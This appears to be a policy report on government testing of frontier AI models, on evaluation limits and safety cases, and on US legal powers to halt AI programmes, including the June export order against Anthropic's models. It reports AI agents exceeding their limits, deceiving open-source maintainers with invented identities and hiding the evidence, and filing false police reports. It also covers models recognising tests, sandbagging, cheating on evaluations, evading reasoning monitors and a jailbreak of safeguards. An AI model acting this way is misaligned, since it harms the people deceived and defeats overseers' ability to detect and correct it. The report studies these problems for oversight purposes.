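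The order left the details of steps 3 to 5 to a voluntary framework, which the White House finished by its deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework is not classified but that the White House declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

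What outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework added several things to the order:

- A covered model must be closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither of these clearly.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments. Only some employees may use them, and detailed logs record who does.
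- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, instead of a single office.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the companies did not get a copy of the final text and have been relying on memory, because the White House barred them from scanning or photographing it. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part.

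Leaving out open models, whose weights anyone can download, weakens the process. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a skill the NSA considers dangerous in a closed model could be freely available within months. AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. The government has less to gain from a 30-day preview of an open model because it can download the model on the day of release, but everyone else can download it that day too.

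### What the window misses

A cyber benchmark would not detect many kinds of uninstructed behaviour. Anthropic's models needed no hacking skill to send Philadelphia police a false murder report or file visa applications. An agent might not need to hack anything to tamper with its successor's training if its developer had already given it permission to edit the code.

The benchmark is relevant to loss of control because a model that exceeds its limits can do more damage if it is good at hacking. A low score is therefore mildly reassuring about how bad an incident could be, but a high score does not show whether one will happen.

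The window also opens late, 30 days before the release to trusted partners. By then the company has usually finished most of the training and may have used the model internally for weeks. A developer could consult officials earlier, since the order covers models under development. But at the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible.

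That request makes sense for judging a release, because results from an early version may not apply to the final one. It is much less useful for preventing loss of control inside the company. A review tied to release might not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the damage in the July breach.

### What secrecy gains and costs

Classifying the tests lets the NSA use information it could not publish, such as the design of secret government networks and intelligence about how foreign hackers work. It also keeps the questions hidden. If they leak into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers, and a developer under commercial pressure who knew the questions could train specifically for the test.

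Outsiders cannot check the results of classified tests. In June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. According to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an unnamed official then said that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, and a legislator without clearance cannot know which the model did in the test.

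More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. Officials may hold results that prove the group wrong, but they could not use those results to persuade anyone.

Developers also learn less. The order allows officials to share assessments with them "as appropriate", but a company told only that its model is above the threshold does not know what to fix. Allied governments may learn nothing. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), they would have to guess how the process works.

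Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Officials could publish what triggers a review and keep the test itself secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that export controls have long worked this way, with published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, and secret methods of assessment. Officials could also let a trusted outsider repeat part of the work. The US and UK governments already know how to test a model together, since CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

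### What cyber tests have measured

Britain publishes more of its results than the United States, so its tests give the best public picture of what government testers can find out. One of UK AISI's main tools is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

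Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarises the institute's post. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between two and three successes could easily be chance, so it does not show that one model is safer than the other.

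Models are improving faster than testers can build harder tests. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest cybersecurity test so far, called Zero Energy. In results published on 1 December, a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in just over five hours, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved it too. The institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. When a model completes the hardest test available, officials cannot tell how much more it can do.

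Scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow. UK AISI found that raising the usual cap changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. In February, it estimated that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months in November 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports both figures. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. An attacker with a large budget could use more.

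Other features of the tests inflate scores. The British ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-guarded bank.

Labels such as "hard" can also mislead. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Neither solved any in the top category. People graded the difficulty, and their ratings do not match what is difficult for these models. A minister therefore cannot infer that a model will fail the hard challenges because it fails most of the medium ones.

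### What tests have revealed about conduct

The clearest British evidence on propensity came from the July evaluation in which agents exceeded their limits in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI ran seven models to compare two cyber ranges, not to measure propensity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and Sol did so in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

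In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. It researched the volunteers who maintained an open-source project, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer still refused the code.

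The percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. But in some runs the agent broke the limits despite having everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The institute was measuring hacking skill and learned about the deception only because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Government testers who recorded only whether a model solved the challenge could have missed the most important finding.

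UK AISI then tested for this behaviour in a full simulation. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. Its safety overview rates Astra as less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 severe flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

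Both sets of results could be right, because a model might follow the rules more often in routine work and break them more often in a hard hacking task with no safeguards. An official who saw only the company's figures would think Astra was an improvement, and one who saw only the British figures would think the opposite. Which result matters more depends on how the model will be used, so a leader needs to know what the testers asked the model to do as well as how it scored.

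### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Models can infer a lot about their surroundings. In April, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, after taking steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

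A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of principles against covert action, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, before acting. The rate of covert actions in their tests then fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

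But the trained model's reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that it was being tested. The researchers altered the reasoning to see whether this affected the model's behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning identified the situation as a test and more common when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

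Researchers can study this only because they can read the model's reasoning, and they may lose that ability. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when testers told them to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

A model can also distort a capability test by cheating, which inflates its score, or by deliberately underperforming, which testers call sandbagging. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. METR also had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In June it gave three estimates and did not consider them robust. A leader who receives one number for a model's ability should ask how the testers treated runs in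 which the model cheated.

A model that mistakes real life for a test poses a different danger. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, its testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude may have been more willing to attack because it thought nothing was real. UK AISI cannot say how far Mythos 5 understood that it was deceiving real people. A model that suspects a test might be more careful in one setting and more reckless in another, so officials cannot correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that every result is too favourable.

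### What a result is worth

Even an honest test with known error rates may tell a leader less than it seems to. Suppose that 1 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test would produce the following:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
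|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe models | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10,000 |
| Share that are dangerous | 5.7% | 0.45% | 1% |

After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 60 out of 1,050, or 5.7 per cent, so most alarms are false. After a clean result, the chance is 40 out of 8,950, or about 0.45 per cent, a little less than half the 1 per cent chance before the test.

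The test should change a decision only if the most risk the leader will accept lies between 0.45 and 5.7 per cent. A leader whose limit is 0.1 per cent should refuse even after a clean result, and one whose limit is 10 per cent should approve even after an alarm. Leaders should set their limit before they see the result, because afterwards it is easy to adjust the limit to fit the result.

The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If 10 per cent of models were dangerous instead of 1 per cent, a model with a clean result would still have a 4.7 per cent chance of being dangerous. An official who starts at 10 per cent and sees a clean result would end up almost as worried as one who starts at 1 per cent and sees an alarm. A test of this quality cannot settle an argument between people like Sacks and Christiano, who begin with very different views of the danger.

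Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes a clean result even less informative. If dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well, so that it caught only 15 per cent of them, a clean result would lower the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 1 per cent to just 0.94 per cent. The developer could still show the official clean result to investors and ministers.

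A second test helps if it fails in different ways from the first. Two independent alarms would raise the chance of danger to about 27 per cent, and two independent clean results would lower it to 0.2 per cent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one, so two tests of the same kind would change the estimate much less. Officials would learn more by combining a behavioural test with evidence the model cannot easily influence, such as an examination of its training data.

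### Safety cases

Officials could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, instead of relying on a score. A licensing law would probably require one, and Britain already requires them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

A developer that wanted to use a new model for internal research might claim that the model could not secretly tamper with its successor. It would have to break this into smaller claims and support each with evidence. It might claim that the model cannot change the training code without a person's approval, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. Officials could then see which claim was weakest. A reviewer would have reason to question whether an attempt would be noticed at Anthropic, whose staff read very few of the transcripts its monitors flag, and whether staff could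 stop one in time at OpenAI, which once took hours to end a run after an alarm.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a developer could argue that a model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for the first argument, applied to hacking. That argument has become hard to make for the strongest models since Astra solved the institute's hardest range. Developers now have to rely more on controls, which reviewers can inspect, or on trustworthiness, which depends on propensity tests that are less reliable when a model recognises it is being tested.

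The main weakness of a safety case is that its author wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A government that accepts safety cases from AI developers should pay a separate team to look for flaws in them, and the leader should read that team's objections alongside the developer's argument.

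### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are independent specialists who work inside a developer, with access to its models, logs and staff much like an employee's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called on 4 December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ANI (2026) reports that Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators in September, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

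The main advantage of embedded evaluators is timing. They can notice during training that a model has begun to cheat, while a 30-day review begins when the model is nearly ready. They can also choose which transcripts to read, and could have asked in late May why an OpenAI agent was using an unauthorised message board. Their job would also be wider than that of the Accord's outside auditors.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could become too deferential to them, especially if they hope to be hired there later. American bank regulators station examiners in the largest banks, and a 2009 review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating AI evaluators regularly and paying them from a common fund would help. A duty to report to the government would also help, because otherwise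 their findings would inform only the company's decisions and not a president's.

Evaluators also need the right to go where the evidence leads, which METR and Redwood did not have when they investigated the July breach.

Safety cases and embedded evaluators would not reliably expose a model that hides its aims well. But they let officials judge whether the company could detect and stop bad behaviour, so officials can make a decision without proof that the model has no hidden aims. For internal use, the company's ability to detect and stop bad behaviour is usually the more practical question, and the 30-day review does not assess it.

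### Testing the tests

Officials could find out how good their tests are by running blind trials. An independent team would plant a fault, such as a hidden loyalty or a habit of sabotaging certain work, in some copies of a model, then hand over all the copies unlabelled. The government's testers would have the usual 30 days to say which copies were faulty.

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether auditors can detect problems deliberately trained into a model. In the 2025 experiment on hidden objectives, the auditors who could only question the model failed to find its objective. UK AISI ran a similar exercise to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another team could not reliably identify them. These results are evidence against a review that relies mainly on questioning a finished model.

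A government trial would have to be fairly large. If testers caught 12 faulty models out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Narrowing that range to ten points either side of the estimate would take more than 90 faulty models. Producing that many is affordable if the team modifies copies of existing models instead of training new ones.

The outcome could change what a leader should do. If the testers caught 90 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the others, a clean result would cut a 1 per cent risk that a model is faulty to about 0.1 per cent, and an alarm would raise it to 31 per cent. A leader could base many decisions on a test like that, and the administration's case for its 30-day window would be much stronger. If the testers caught 60 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the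 others, officials would do better to spend the time checking the company's controls.

Planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident in training, and a future model might hide its aims better than any copy researchers have altered. Success in a blind trial would therefore show only that testers can find faults people have thought of. Failure would be more informative, because testers who miss a planted fault will probably miss subtler ones too.

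Officials could also check how accurate their forecasts are for real models. Before each release, the NSA and CAISSI could record how likely they think a control incident is over the following six months, then compare their forecasts with what happened. They could publish the results without revealing any test questions. The NSA has already had access to enough models to start.

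## Powers to stop a programme and what happened when they were used

Test results and incident reports are useful only if leaders can act on them, and the Trump administration thinks it can. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). Critics say that Congress wrote those tools for other purposes, and that the administration used them badly in June, when it forced Anthropic's two most advanced models offline.

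Most of this argument is about public release. No American law plainly lets the president stop a company from training a dangerous model or using one internally, so officials who wanted to do that would have to apply a law beyond its original purpose.

### What American law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce usually publishes its controls, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips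 and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The power is about foreigners, so it gives officials no direct way to stop Americans from training or using a model.

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting rule, lets the president prioritise defence orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might try to use it to divert a data centre's computing power from a dangerous training run. Lawyers would dispute that use, because the act exists to get things produced. Congress must renew most of the act's powers periodically.

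The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who has declared a national emergency to block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The act would cover a Chinese company renting American chips to train a model, but would be hard to apply to an American company whose model escapes in California. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the act does not authorise tariffs.

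The government can also refuse to buy from a developer and tell contractors not to use its products in federal work. A procurement ban costs the developer money, but the developer can still train models, use them and sell them to other customers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has made companies delete algorithms built on data they had obtained improperly, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It could plausibly act against a developer that lied about its safeguards. But its cases often take months or years, and it would have to show likely harm to consumers, which is difficult when only a company's own staff use the model.

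Prosecutors with evidence of a crime can ask a judge for a warrant to seize computers. But federal hacking law generally requires intent, so a company whose agents broke into other people's systems without being told to may not have committed a crime.

### What other governments can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Developers that refuse face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

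This is much closer to a stopping power than anything in American law, because the act names the procedure and the possible measures in advance. But it mainly concerns models on the European market. The exemption for research and testing before release, which complicated the reporting of the Hugging Face breach, also limits the power to stop a programme. Under the act's preamble, a company's own model generally does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. The Commission could therefore be unable to order a recall of a dangerous model that a developer uses for its own research. By October the enforcement steps the Commission had publicly described were requests for information.

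Britain has no law for halting an AI model, and UK AISI tests models by agreement with developers. In a grave emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations that requisition property or ban specified activities. Australia's critical infrastructure law is more precise, and lets the government direct the operator of an important asset, including some data centres, during a serious cyber incident. As a last resort, Australia's signals intelligence agency can intervene directly on the operator's computers. These powers might help if AI agents had taken over a data centre, but probably not if a developer had decided to train a risky model. China's 2023 rules let regulators suspend a generative AI service, but exempt systems that a company has not offered to the public.

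| Power | Training | Internal use | Release | Foreign access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Only by excluding foreign staff | Only by excluding foreign staff | Indirectly | Yes, though remote access is disputed | Does not cover Americans |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by reallocating computing power | Perhaps, in the same way | No | No | Exists to increase production |
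| US emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign link | Only with a foreign link | Only with a foreign link | Yes | Threat must come substantially from abroad |
| US procurement ban | No | No | Government and its contractors only | No | Developer can sell elsewhere |
| FTC action | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, if the conduct is unfair or deceptive | No | Slow |
| European Commission | No | Mostly not | Yes, in the EU | Covers foreign developers who sell in the EU | Mainly covers models on the market |

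### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a general-use version of Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for hacking, and Fable 5 had safeguards to stop customers from using its hacking skills. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source said only that officials knew of the release and did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

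Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

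The order followed on Friday, 12 June. The times are Washington time:

- *Early Friday.* By the administration's account, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model.
- *1 pm.* By Anthropic's account, the government called and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.
- *5:21 pm.* Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on both models.
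- *About 10 pm.* Users lost access to Fable.

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality within a few hours, and it said Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

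A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have obeyed the letter and continued to serve Americans. A president therefore cannot count on an export rule to take a model offline for everyone.

### What evidence the government gave

Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no details of the danger and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a limited set of answers rather than most of what the safeguards block. It essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and found that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

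Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that network defenders would ask. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the administration that month also sided with Anthropic.

The administration's supporters considered the jailbreak much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

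Officials also gave other reasons. One told Axios on 12 June that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Lutnick's letter mentioned foreign military intelligence. These concerns overlap, because a foreign spy could use the jailbreak to attack government networks. But while Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, it could do little to protect the government's networks or rule out every foreign spy. It could not tell from these explanations what would be enough to get the order lifted.

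Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said his bureau had not done the technical assessment itself and pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISI. A US official also told Axios that the government ran its own tests. But Lutnick sent the letter about a day after Amazon's warning, so any tests that informed the decision must have been quick.

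The testing centre and the NSA later rejected Anthropic's first fixes, which suggests that the government's technical staff saw a real problem, though other developers may have had it too. An administration official argued that other models were less capable than Mythos, and the same jailbreak would be more dangerous in a stronger model. But to justify treating Anthropic differently, officials needed to show that the jailbreak gave users something that weaker models could not, and nothing they made public at the time showed this.

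### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. Axios reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, went through how the models behave under stress with government specialists.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what would persuade him to lift the order, who would decide, and whether the government had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later.

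Lutnick partly eased the controls on 26 June. He allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic said the partners operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model the public had been using, remained offline.

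He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable by the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to do three things:

- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane counts 18 days between the order and its withdrawal in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

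Anthropic thus agreed to report malicious activity, which Congress had not required of any developer. Other companies were also affected. On the day Lutnick eased the order, OpenAI said it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. One person told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

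The executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, and the administration can say that OpenAI agreed to its request. But Kessler said the government could use its export powers against companies that did not follow the voluntary process. A developer that has watched officials take a rival's main product offline may not feel free to refuse.

Anthropic's customers also learned that they could lose a model overnight. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026) that users of OpenAI's and Google's models would now expect the same risk.

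### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of being diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

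The most serious objection is that customers used the models remotely, sending questions and receiving answers while the weights stayed on servers. Commerce published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce the power to control remote access, and this suggests that Commerce does not already have it.

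Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. The weights fit the law best, but a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, because customers never receive the weights. Officials could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. In his view, a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters reliably blocked such answers, which was in dispute.

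The breadth of the letter was also new. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick applied his order to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on business. The House letter asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the emerging-technology provision requires. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

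A lawsuit might have settled some of these questions. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Export law exempts most Commerce Department decisions from the ordinary rules on court review, so challengers usually have to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. If the government withdraws an order, a court may also decide there is nothing left to rule on.

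The critics have the better argument on remote access, because Commerce itself shared their view for years. Even so, a judge might not have lifted the order quickly, since courts are reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that covers remote access and specifies when officials may use that power. Mayer Brown suggests the smaller step of having Commerce publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold.

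William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the US Commerce Department, doubts that either strict or loose controls would work. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he argues that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage rivals to develop their own technology, as happened with satellites and encryption, while loose controls let adversaries obtain the technology. He predicted that Anthropic would probably satisfy the government with better defences and testing, but warned that no technical fix is permanent. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, likewise thinks that any useful model can be jailbroken. If officials removed every model with a narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic feared, few could stay on sale.

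### What the order would not have stopped

The administration showed that it could make a cooperative company withdraw a model from the public in under five hours. This would be useful if customers were misusing a model, but much less useful against loss of control inside the company. The letter did not order Anthropic to stop training, and its American employees could legally have kept using both models. If the danger had been an agent tampering with its successor's training, that training could have continued with a smaller staff.

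The order could even have made such a problem harder to fix. Rozenshtein pointed out that excluding foreigners might remove some of the researchers needed to solve it. Lutnick took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, and then only for Mythos 5. An emergency order aimed at loss of control should stop the model's work while letting the safety team keep its access.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

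The government had already used a different power against Anthropic earlier in the year. Contract talks had broken down after the company refused to allow uses for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at the end of February that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and the department formally notified the company in early March. Congress gave agencies this power so they could exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or subvert.

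Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei said the formal notice was much narrower and covered only the use of Anthropic's model Claude in Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms, which would have removed the company's restrictions. Some people hope the same law could be used to halt a dangerous programme.

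Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes with different routes to judicial review. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case, so that designation remained in force. Both rulings were preliminary, and Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court.

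The designation did not stop Anthropic from developing anything, and the company released Fable 5 about three months after the formal notice. The designation matters here mainly because of its effect on trust. The government had penalised Anthropic for restricting its models too much, and in June penalised it for restricting them too little. Officials can reconcile the two positions, since one concerned military use and the other criminals and foreign spies. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling out the company. In a real emergency, a developer that suspects a political motive may spend hours disputing an order it ought to obey.

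### After control is lost

Withdrawing a model from customers does little to stop an agent already running on other people's computers. A government would have to find the agent, cut it off and make sure no copies remained.

The developer would have to act first, as the October guidance expects. Cloud companies would come next, because they can shut down rented servers that an agent has taken over. Their contracts usually allow this, so they could act without a government order. If the developer owns its data centres, no outside cloud company could do the same.

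The FBI could then help clean up victims' computers. In 2021 it obtained a warrant to enter hundreds of privately owned mail servers remotely and delete tools that hackers had left on them, without first asking each owner. It might do the same with software left behind by an AI agent, if it knew what to look for. For large cyber incidents, President Obama's 2016 directive put the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of investigating and working out who was behind the attack. It made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping victims and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responsible for intelligence support. The directive predates autonomous agents and does not name an official to decide whether a developer must shut down its own systems.

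The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president one far more drastic power, to close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Using it would also cut off service to hospitals, banks and the responders.

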